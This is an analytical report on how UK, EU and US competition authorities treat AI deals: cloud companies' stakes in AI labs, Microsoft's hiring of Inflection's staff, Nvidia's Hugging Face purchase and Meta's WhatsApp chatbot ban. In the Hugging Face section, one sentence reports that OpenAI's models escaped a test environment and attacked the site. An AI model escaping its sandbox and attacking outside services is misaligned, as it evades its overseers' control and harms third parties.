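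The Act recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, usually a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where a company can determine another's commercial policy without owning a majority. The lowest is material influence, where it can affect that policy but can't dictate it. Under the CMA's guidance, more than 25% of the votes will usually give material influence, because that is enough to block special resolutions, and the CMA may look at any stake of 15% or more. A smaller stake can also give material influence if a board seat, a loan or a supply contract gives the investor further influence over the company. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* reports that the CMA examined Amazon's 16% stake in the food delivery company Deliveroo partly because Amazon also had a board seat and supplied Deliveroo's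 cloud computing.

A company can face a new review if it moves up a level of control, but not if it increases its influence within the same level, and this rule decided the OpenAI case.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) sets out the two ways a deal could meet the size test when the CMA reviewed these partnerships. Either the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. The second option is very flexible because the CMA can choose the product or service and how to measure it, and its choice doesn't have to match a market that an economist would recognise.

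If a deal meets these tests, the CMA can investigate whether it may substantially lessen competition. The first phase of a review lasts up to 40 working days. If the CMA then sees a realistic prospect of harm to competition, the companies can offer remedies or face a longer second phase, after which the CMA can prohibit the deal. None of the five AI deals reached the second phase.

| Deal | Decision date | Stake or payment | Finding | Main reason |
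|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 17, 2024 | €15 million in bonds, convertible into less than 1% of the shares | Not a merger | No material influence |
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 4, 2024 | Payments for a licence and legal waivers; most of the staff moved to Microsoft | A merger, cleared | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 27, 2024 | $4 billion, convertible into non-voting shares | Not a merger | Too small under both size tests |
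| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 19, 2024 | Non-voting shares (percentage redacted) and convertible debt | Not a merger | No material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 5, 2025 | More than $13 billion | Not a new merger | Material influence since 2019, but no later move to de facto control |

Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. It bought most of its computing from other suppliers, sold its models on Amazon's platform as well as Microsoft's, and had given Microsoft neither a board seat nor a veto. The CMA explained that it would have been worried by a contract that made a developer so dependent on one cloud company that the company could influence its commercial decisions. The law firm Weil notes that the AI cases gave the CMA a chance to consider when contracts, rather than shares, can confer material influence.

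Google's deal with Anthropic was a closer case. Silicon Republic reports that Google agreed in 2023 to invest $2 billion in Anthropic. Google also had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). But Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors had the same or similar consultation rights. Google first obtained rights of this kind in a side letter of October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment. An authority that relies on press releases to choose its cases could easily miss such terms.

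Amazon had similar rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not decide whether they amounted to material influence, because the deal met neither size threshold for merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25% under each definition of their products that the CMA tried.

### Inflection: when hiring a team is a merger

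Inflection was a start-up whose chatbot, Pi, was designed to be unusually good at handling emotions. In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of its staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) values the deal at $650 million. Inflection kept Pi, its users and ownership of its technology.

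Microsoft argued that it had not bought a business. It said that employers routinely hire each other's staff, and that each person had accepted an offer that didn't depend on anyone else's. It said it had taken the licence only so that the new employees could use what they knew without being sued.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) relies on a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about SeaFrance, a bankrupt ferry company, which distinguishes buying a business from buying "bare assets". Under that judgment, a buyer has acquired a business if it got more than it could have got by hiring people and buying equipment separately, and if the extra value came from those people and assets having already worked together. The CMA thought Microsoft met this test because it had gained a team with established projects and shared know-how that could start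 at once on its Copilot chatbot, and had made no job offers until Inflection agreed to the waiver. AI products also go out of date quickly without the people who develop them. The CMA concluded that hiring such a team could be a merger "even without further assets".

The deal still had to pass the size test, and Inflection's UK turnover was too low, so the CMA counted visits to chatbot websites in the UK in February 2024. It treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft and Inflection together had between 60% and 70% of visits. Inflection's Pi contributed at most 5 percentage points of this, which was enough because the law requires only some increase in share. The data left out visits through apps, but the CMA considered them good enough to decide whether it could review the deal.

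The CMA then cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had struggled to keep the ones it gained. Competitors did not regard Pi's emotional skills as a threat and could have copied them if customers began to value them. Inflection had barely started its plan to sell models to businesses, and none of the potential customers who had looked at its model saw a reason to prefer it to established rivals' models.

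The clearance seems reasonable on this evidence, but the ruling on jurisdiction matters more. If a cloud company hired most of the staff of a leading lab, the CMA could use the same reasoning to review the deal and might well find harm. A remedy would be difficult, though, because an authority can't order engineers to go back to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell shares. It would have to stop the hiring in advance, and UK law doesn't generally require companies to report a merger before completing it. Microsoft's deal had already taken effect when the CMA began its review.

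### OpenAI: too small to review, then too late

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was far more important, but the CMA never assessed whether it harmed competition. The CMA invited comments on December 8, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and within days he was back in charge with a mostly new board. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had gone from having material influence over OpenAI to having de facto control.

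The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) finds that Microsoft was influential in the events around Sam Altman's dismissal and return as OpenAI's CEO but didn't drive them. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but its views weren't decisive.

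The CMA then looked at funding, computing and rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft was the largest investor and had used that position to exert "considerable influence". Its control over OpenAI's supply of computing had affected which products OpenAI could sell and whom it could work with. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's. OpenAI raised the idea with Microsoft, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The published decision redacts Microsoft's response. OpenAI had first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence, but in September 2024 it changed its account and described five critical inputs that Microsoft could use to influence it.

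But OpenAI had also raised money from new investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, made a deal with Apple, and launched products that competed with Microsoft's. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA gave particular weight to that change and concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but couldn't determine OpenAI's policy. If the CMA had decided six months earlier, when OpenAI depended more on Microsoft, the result could have been different.

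Because the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of control over OpenAI hadn't changed, it could only have reviewed the material influence that Microsoft accepted it had held since 2019. But the four months for reviewing the 2019 deal had long expired by the time Microsoft briefed the CMA about its $10 billion investment in early 2023, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. The CMA had not looked into the 2019 deal at the time because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, so the deal would probably have failed the size test.

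Because Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, it could increase its investment from $1 billion to more than $13 billion without a review. The CMA relied on that partnership to count ChatGPT as a Microsoft product so that it could review the Inflection deal, but it couldn't review the partnership itself. Parliament could close this gap by letting the CMA examine any large new investment by a company that already has material influence, but the CMA would then have to look at many ordinary funding rounds.

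According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry opened on March 4, 2025 and closed the next day. The CMA had already spent 15 months collecting evidence, and the 40-day limit starts only when the formal inquiry opens. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the only question left was whether Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased since 2019. The companies changed their contracts while the CMA was trying to answer it. A slow review can reduce a problem if companies loosen their ties during the review, but it also lets them change the facts on which the authority will decide.

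None of the five reviews led to a remedy because the CMA can impose or accept one only after finding that a merger threatens competition. In the Inflection review, it looked for such a threat and found none. The other four reviews ended before the CMA assessed the effect on competition, and it stressed that closing the OpenAI case didn't mean the partnership raised no concerns.

### Did the push for growth soften the CMA?

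In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The CMA's decision on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI came six weeks later. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics connected the two events, and Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft's OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* also links the decision to the government's growth agenda in its headline. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports criticism from Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a digital rights campaign group.

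The timing of the decisions is evidence against the charge. The CMA had closed the other four cases before Gurr arrived, and it decided Mistral before the government that appointed him was elected. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, signed both the Mistral and the OpenAI decisions. The CMA also stretched merger law to cover a round of hiring in the Inflection case, which a regulator trying to please large technology companies would be unlikely to do.

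The law left the CMA a choice over OpenAI. The CMA accepted that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control, and at this stage it only needed to believe that a merger situation "may be" present. It had documents showing that Microsoft used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own. A bolder authority could have gone on to examine the effects on competition, though Microsoft might have challenged it in court. Politics may have influenced a close decision, but nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the stated reasons are enough to explain the result.

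In January 2025, after most of these decisions, the turnover threshold rose from £70 million to £100 million, which lets more small deals avoid review. The same reform added a test for large buyers. The CMA can now review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of some product or service in the UK and more than £350 million of UK turnover, and the other has a connection to the UK, even if the two don't sell the same thing. Amazon would very probably meet this test, so the CMA could not have dismissed its Anthropic deal on size alone and would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence. The change would have made no difference to the Mistral, Alphabet or OpenAI decisions. In early 2026 the government consulted on making both the share-of-supply test and material influence more predictable, which could leave the CMA less room to review unusual deals such as Inflection.

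### Cloud computing: strong findings and voluntary promises

Under its newer powers, the CMA can set rules for a company with strategic market status at any time, whether or not there has been a merger. It could therefore deal with a cloud company's treatment of AI developers long after the original investment.

The CMA seemed likely to use these powers on cloud computing. In July 2025 an independent group within the CMA finished a 21-month investigation of the UK market and found that competition was "not working well", according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025). AWS and Microsoft together received up to 70% of customers' spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. Each had roughly 30% to 40%, with Google a distant third. The group blamed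 technical and commercial barriers that discouraged customers from switching providers. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for AWS and Google to compete.

The group was less critical of the cloud companies on AI. According to the CMA's summary in the OpenAI decision, the group provisionally found that Microsoft, AWS and Google had strong positions in renting out the specialised chips that AI needs, but that access to a particular AI model wasn't yet a strong reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. This somewhat weakens the fear that a cloud company could win the wider cloud market by keeping a popular model to itself, at least as of early 2025.

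The group recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating both AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status in cloud services, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA seeks to enhance competition and customer choice in UK cloud infrastructure*. On March 31, 2026, the CMA's board decided against doing so. It accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on interoperability and on egress fees, the charges for moving data out of a cloud, Tech Policy Press reports. The board did order an investigation into Microsoft's business software.

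The charge that the CMA has become too lenient is more persuasive here than in the OpenAI case, because it could legally have opened the investigations and its own experts had recommended doing so. The law firm Steptoe describes the CMA as turning from "ball-breaker to deal-maker" and notes that it also accepted voluntary commitments from Apple and Google over their app stores. Macfarlanes calls the cloud decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers. The CMA argues that commitments could take effect sooner than rules imposed after a long investigation. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* quotes the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, as saying that the package was driving changes across both markets. If the companies break their commitments, the CMA can still open the investigations, but it can't fine them for the breach.

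The commitments would also do little for a frontier lab such as Anthropic, because they don't affect the spending it has agreed to or the software it has written for one cloud's chips.

In its software investigation, the CMA proposed on October 16, 2026 to give Microsoft strategic market status in its "business software ecosystem". The designation would cover five digital activities, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), and the CMA's plans for possible further work include cloud licensing, AI features and security software. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, adds that the CMA is looking at bundling and at how Copilot's rivals fare. The page for the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives February 13, 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

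The FTC is asking Microsoft's competitors about much the same practices, but the CMA may be able to act sooner because it wouldn't first have to prove in court that Microsoft broke the law. The CMA could order Microsoft to offer fair licensing terms and to let rival AI assistants work inside Office as well as Copilot does. That would directly help OpenAI and Anthropic, since many of their business customers spend the working day in Microsoft's software.

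### Google search, AI answers and Gemini

The CMA has used its powers most fully against Google. In October 2025 it gave Google strategic market status in general search, where Google handles more than 90% of British queries. The designation covers AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode, but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

This boundary makes legal sense because Google had entrenched market power in search but not in chatbots, where ChatGPT was well ahead. But a person can ask AI Mode or Gemini the same question and get an answer from Google's models either way. If people move from AI Mode to Gemini, the CMA's rules will cover less of what Google does with its web index, even if Google's control over information hardly changes.

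The rules can still affect competition in AI through search. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of Google's AI answers while staying in its search results. Judge Mehta refused American publishers a similar right, but the CMA has more freedom than he did because it is regulating Google's market position, not correcting a past offence. For the same reason, it could propose opening Google's choice screen to AI assistants, which may give ChatGPT a place on British phones without an order separating Gemini from Android.

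### The EU designates AWS and Azure

The European Commission has gone further than the CMA on cloud computing. On November 18, 2025, it opened two investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, and a third into whether the Act suits cloud computing. It designated both on December 8, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The usual test counts users, which fits cloud services badly because they sell mainly to businesses. The Commission instead weighed factors such as size and the cost of switching, and found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*.

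Amazon and Microsoft now have six months to comply. They must make it easier for customers to move their data and to switch between software services offered on their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). These duties are much firmer than the promises the CMA accepted in March, but they don't affect Amazon's shares in Anthropic or Microsoft's in OpenAI, or require either company to give rival labs fair access to chips. The third investigation is still open and could lead the Commission to propose rules specifically for cloud computing.

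## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face: a chip maker buys a distribution channel

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face outright. The deal would give the leading supplier of AI chips the main site from which developers download open models, which their makers let anyone run. Cloud companies had instead gained influence over AI labs through partial stakes and supply contracts, and officials spent months deciding whether they could review those deals. European officials may still struggle to review Nvidia's purchase, even though it is a full acquisition, because Hugging Face has little revenue.

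### What Hugging Face does, and where CUDA comes in

Training a model produces a huge set of numbers called weights. A lab that wants to share a model uploads the weights to Hugging Face, usually with a page describing what the model does. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that lets users download a model from the site and run it with a few lines of code. The company earns money from subscriptions and running models for business customers. According to Nvidia's announcement of the deal, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds over 3 million models.

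CUDA is the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia doesn't support it on any others. Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls ready-made CUDA routines when it runs on an Nvidia chip. A rival such as AMD has to supply its own version of those routines and make sure every popular model works with them. If a model crashes on an AMD chip, few developers will look for the cause, since they can rent an Nvidia chip instead. *Generative artificial intelligence* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024), the French competition authority's opinion on the industry, lists dependence on CUDA among its concerns. The authority's long investigation of Nvidia was almost complete by July 2026, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

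Hugging Face's engineers maintain versions of their software for chips from Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Amazon, so a developer who picks a model from the site has a fair chance of running it on a non-Nvidia chip. An owner could weaken that support without removing any models from the site.

Hugging Face used to avoid close ties to any one chip maker. When it raised money in 2023, its investors included Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. Parsers VC's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's $500M Bid* reports that it later turned down a $500 million offer from Nvidia to stay neutral. If the report is right, Hugging Face abandoned that position by selling to Nvidia.

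### The deal, the pledge and the inquiries

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000, about 86 times its annual revenue of roughly $150 million. The price alludes to 129303, the code number of the hugging-face emoji from which the company takes its name. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had approached him.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". He said developers would be free to choose their models, clouds and chips, and Nvidia would not require them to use its own hardware. But the pledge has no end date, no penalty and no outside judge. It also doesn't cover the order of search results, the time Hugging Face takes to support a rival's new chip, or what Nvidia may learn about the site's users, so Nvidia could keep the pledge and still favour its own chips. MLex's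 *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the pledge will become the central issue in the reviews.

The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to two unnamed sources cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that CNBC separately confirmed an inquiry. The department was already investigating Nvidia's sales practices, deals and stakes in other companies. It declined to comment on the purchase but said it would keep prioritising the "advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This unusual remark from an antitrust enforcer suggests that officials will weigh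 the pace of AI development as well as competition.

In Europe, ten civil-society organisations have asked competition authorities to investigate. According to Bologa, they argue that open models could free European companies from dependence on a few model developers, but that Nvidia could then make those companies dependent on its chips. Bologa also writes that Nvidia is seeking exclusive arrangements that would tie Hugging Face to Nvidia's products, but gives no details.

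As of early December 2026, the Justice Department had announced no decision, and no European authority appeared to have opened a formal review. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

### Neutral between models, but between chips?

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. If owning Hugging Face raised those sales by about 0.034%, the increase would match all of Hugging Face's revenue over the same period. Nvidia therefore has much more reason to care which chips the site's users choose than whether the site makes money.

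The same figures support the deal. Nvidia could run the site at a loss indefinitely, and Hugging Face has heavy responsibilities for a company of its size. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the site, according to Fortune (2026). An analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". Nvidia says it would spend on reliability, safety and model evaluation. This is a decent argument that Hugging Face needed a rich backer, but it doesn't establish that the backer had to be a chip maker or own the whole company.

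Nvidia also gains from open models. Its largest customers are trying to depend on it less by designing their own chips or using rivals' chips. A hospital or car maker that runs a free model on rented machines will probably use Nvidia's chips. Better free models will bring more such customers, so Nvidia would damage its own business if it drove model makers away from Hugging Face.

But that self-interest protects open access for models much better than it protects equal treatment of chips. Nvidia wants Chinese, French and American labs to upload their models, but would rather nobody ran them on AMD hardware. So Huang's pledge to support models "from every model builder" is fairly believable without enforcement, whereas his pledge to support other companies' chips would require Nvidia to help its competitors.

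The most likely harm is therefore that Hugging Face would favor Nvidia's hardware. Without blocking anyone, Nvidia could assign more engineers to its own chips, list them first when a user chooses where to run a model, and let AMD's version arrive three weeks late. It could also favor its chips less visibly through file formats. Nvidia's newest chips have circuits for NVFP4, a compact number format that it designed. If Hugging Face offered popular models in NVFP4 before other compact formats, those models would run especially well on Nvidia's chips.

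Hugging Face also has information that Nvidia's sales staff would find useful. It can see which models a company downloads and, if it runs them for the company, which chips it uses. Labs and chip makers often show it unreleased products so that its software will work with them on launch day. With this information, Nvidia could learn that a customer was testing AMD's chips and offer that customer a discount. The FTC's staff raised a similar concern about cloud companies, but they had contracts and internal documents showing that information had changed hands, whereas the concern about Nvidia is still a prediction.

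The third possible harm is that Nvidia might steer developers towards its own open models. It is already the largest contributor to the site, with more than 500 models, and Stan reports that it is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, another maker of open models. Better placement in search results could draw users to these models. This harm would probably be weaker than the first two, because users can mostly compare models easily on Hugging Face.

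Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, is a useful precedent. The European Commission cleared it in 2018, reasoning that making the site less open would only reduce its value, because developers could leave. GitHub stayed open, and its coding assistant now offers models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. But Microsoft had no chip business to protect, whereas Nvidia could use Hugging Face's software to make models run better on its own chips than on its rivals'. GitHub gave Microsoft no similar control over how well programs ran on Windows and competing operating systems.

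### Run:ai and the problem of small revenues

US law requires companies to report most purchases priced above roughly $130 million and wait before completing them, so the Justice Department can review Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. The EU's main test is based on sales, and Hugging Face's are far too low to meet it.

Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai for $700 million raised the same difficulty in 2024. Run:ai made software that divides work among the chips in a data centre, and its revenue was negligible. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to review a deal that falls below the EU's thresholds. The Commission had been accepting such requests even from countries that couldn't review the deal themselves. The EU's highest court ruled against the practice in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina.

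Some countries have since offered another route through "call-in" powers, which let a competition authority demand notification of a deal below its normal thresholds if it sees a risk to competition. Italy's authority used this power to call in the Run:ai purchase and referred it to the European Commission. Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes how the Commission turned to such referrals after losing the Illumina case.

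The European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai without conditions on December 20, 2024. It found that Nvidia was dominant in data-centre GPUs but had "neither the technical ability nor the incentive" to make them work badly with software that competed with Run:ai's, according to Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai*. The decision is a poor guide to Hugging Face, which supports AMD's chips now. AMD had no support to lose in the Run:ai deal because Run:ai supported only Nvidia's chips beforehand, according to the *European Antitrust Bimonthly Bulletin* from Wilson Sonsini, which represented Run:ai.

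ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), a submission from a coalition of campaign groups, argues more broadly that Nvidia was using software to build another barrier around its chips. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* warns against relying on Nvidia's promise to make the software open source. Nvidia partly kept that promise by releasing Run:ai's scheduler as open source in April 2025, but it continued to sell the full platform.

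Nvidia sued the Commission even though it had won approval. It argues that a country cannot refer a deal using "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Nvidia v Commission*, 2025), and that Italy's request came too late. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026, and judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The court is due to rule on December 16, 2026.

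If Nvidia wins on its first argument, no country could use a call-in power to refer the Hugging Face deal to the European Commission, unless the Commission won an appeal. A win on timing alone would matter much less, because countries could act faster. If Nvidia loses, any country with a call-in power could try to refer the deal. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that nine EU countries have this power and another 12 are due to get it. The official in the title, Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition commission, warned that without referrals several national authorities might review the same deal at different times.

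Even if Nvidia won completely, European countries could still review the purchase under their own call-in powers. Germany and Austria can also review deals above a set price if the target does substantial business there, and they could then refer the purchase to the Commission without relying on a call-in. Under *Towercast*, a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court, authorities can treat an acquisition by a dominant company as a possible abuse of dominance, even after it closes. Outside the EU, the UK's new test for large buyers would probably cover the purchase too. But the Commission would lose the simplest way to conduct one review for the whole EU.

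### Arm and Groq: a blocked purchase and a licence

Nvidia has tried to buy a neutral supplier before. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs to most of the chip industry, including Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia promised to keep the licences open to everyone, but the CMA decided in 2021 that its proposed conduct remedies were not enough. The FTC sued that December, arguing that Nvidia could hold back competitors who relied on Arm and would see the confidential plans they shared with Arm. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in February 2022.

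The concerns about Arm resemble those about Hugging Face, but Arm was much harder to replace. A company that builds its chips on Arm's designs needs years to switch to another, while a developer can download the same open model from another site in an afternoon. Arm's customers also included some of the world's largest technology companies, which could explain to officials what they stood to lose.

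Arm's later history complicates the case for prohibition, because it suggests that blocking a purchase keeps a supplier independent of one buyer but doesn't ensure that the supplier stays neutral. Arm remained independent of Nvidia, sold shares to the public in 2023, and then began to compete with its own customers. According to Bologa, the FTC is reportedly investigating whether Arm is using its control of processor designs to gain an advantage in data-centre chips.

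| Nvidia deal | Price | Form | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox (2019) | $7 billion | Purchase | Completed in 2020 after China imposed conditions |
| Arm (2020) | $40 billion | Purchase | Abandoned in 2022 after the FTC sued |
| Run:ai (2024) | $700 million | Purchase | Cleared by the Commission; Nvidia disputes its right to review |
| Groq (2025) | $20 billion | Licence and hiring | Justice Department asking whether the form was meant to avoid review |
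| Hugging Face (2026) | $12.93 billion | Purchase | Justice Department inquiry |

Nvidia used a different structure for its December 2025 deal with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running trained models. It paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other leaders. Under US rules, an exclusive patent licence counts as a purchase of assets, which companies may have to report, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not.

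Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal objected that Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal could remove a competitor and entrench Nvidia's dominance (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The FTC's chairman had announced in January that the agency would look into deals in which one company hires another's staff (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). By September the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026), nine months after Groq's engineers had moved to Nvidia. The UK had already treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger.

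Groq competed directly with Nvidia in chips, so their deal arguably deserved closer scrutiny than the purchase of Hugging Face, but it received less. If officials are strict only with ordinary acquisitions, companies have a reason to structure their deals in other ways.

### Prohibition, a monitored commitment or clearance

To block the purchase, the Justice Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the deal may substantially lessen competition. The government has lost several cases against purchases that joined two layers of an industry, including its challenges to AT&T's purchase of Time Warner in 2018 and Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023. In both cases, the judges gave weight to the buyer's promises to keep supplying rivals, so Nvidia could also use Huang's pledge as a defence in court.

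The department would need to show that Hugging Face is hard to avoid. Alibaba runs a similar site called ModelScope, and a developer can point Hugging Face's own software at a copy of the site by changing one setting. But most developers never change a default, and a new site would have to attract both the people who upload models and the people who download them. The best evidence would come from AMD and Intel, if they could show how many of their sales depend on Hugging Face's support for their chips. Prohibiting the purchase would also work better if Hugging Face had another source of money, perhaps a group of investors with small stakes. Meta did something similar in 2022 when it handed PyTorch to a non-profit foundation with several large companies on its board.

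A binding commitment would make Huang's pledge legally enforceable and fill its gaps. The EU required one when it approved Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, in 2020. Google promised that for ten years it would keep Fitbit's health data out of its advertising business and let rival devices work with Android, and an independent trustee checked its compliance. A commitment for Hugging Face would need to cover search rankings, default settings and how long Hugging Face takes to support each company's chips. It should also stop Hugging Face's staff from passing customers' data to Nvidia, and let other sites copy the public models freely.

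Much of this would be easier to check than a cloud company's queue for chips, because Hugging Face develops most of its software in public. A monitor could record how many days each model takes after release to run properly on each chip, and compare those delays with the ones before the purchase. Budgets and staffing are not public, so the monitor would need access to internal records and engineers who understand them. It would also need a quick way to settle complaints, because a rival that waits two years for a ruling may have missed a whole generation of chips.

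Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, shows the risks of such commitments. China approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In 2025, when US export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, the Chinese regulator accused it of breaking the conditions. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports a lawmaker's statement in December 2026 that Nvidia had also agreed to keep important technology outside the United States. Nvidia's top lawyer had told House committees that the company accepted China's terms, and *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (Associated Press, 2026) describes some of them as non-public. Governments can use merger conditions for purposes other than competition, and outsiders can't check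 conditions they have never seen, so any commitment on Hugging Face should be published in full.

A monitored commitment still looks like the best of the three responses on the present evidence. It addresses the likely harm, favouritism between chips, and leaves Nvidia free to fund the site. The case for prohibition would be stronger if evidence from AMD and Intel showed heavy dependence on Hugging Face. The Commission may also be less willing than US judges to trust conduct rules. It thought that only a sale of part of Google's advertising business would end the company's conflict of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

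To clear the purchase without conditions, officials would need to be confident that users would notice favouritism and leave. Users would notice a missing model at once, but probably not a model that ran 15% slower than it should on an AMD chip. Officials could still sue later, although the Google cases took years. If they clear the purchase, they should first measure how quickly and how well Hugging Face supports each chip today, because without that record nobody could later prove that service to Nvidia's rivals had got worse.

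## WhatsApp and rival AI assistants: ordering access instead of separation

Nvidia might one day favour its own chips on Hugging Face, but Meta has already shut rivals out of a distribution channel it owns. In January 2026 it banned competing AI assistants from its messaging app, WhatsApp, and kept its own. Authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU ordered Meta to let the rivals back in before deciding whether it had broken the law. They chose this access remedy rather than trying to separate WhatsApp from Meta's AI business.

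### How chatbots reached people through WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than 2 billion users worldwide, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* (2026). It has more than 150 million in Brazil, where it is on 99% of smartphones.

Businesses such as airlines and shops can answer customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API, which connects a company's own computers to the app. AI developers used the same interface for chatbots. A user sent a question to the chatbot's phone number, and the developer's server sent back the model's answer. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were available this way, as were assistants from smaller companies such as Luzia and Zapia.

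Much of the dispute comes from how Meta prices the interface. In *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, a ruling from Brazil's competition authority, Gomes (2026) explains that Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, messages about orders and payments, and one-time passwords. Customer service replies are free for 24 hours after a user writes to the business, and each new message from the user restarts the 24 hours. Meta gives these replies away because it expects the same businesses to send paid messages too. But a chatbot mostly answers questions, so its developer could run the whole service without paying Meta.

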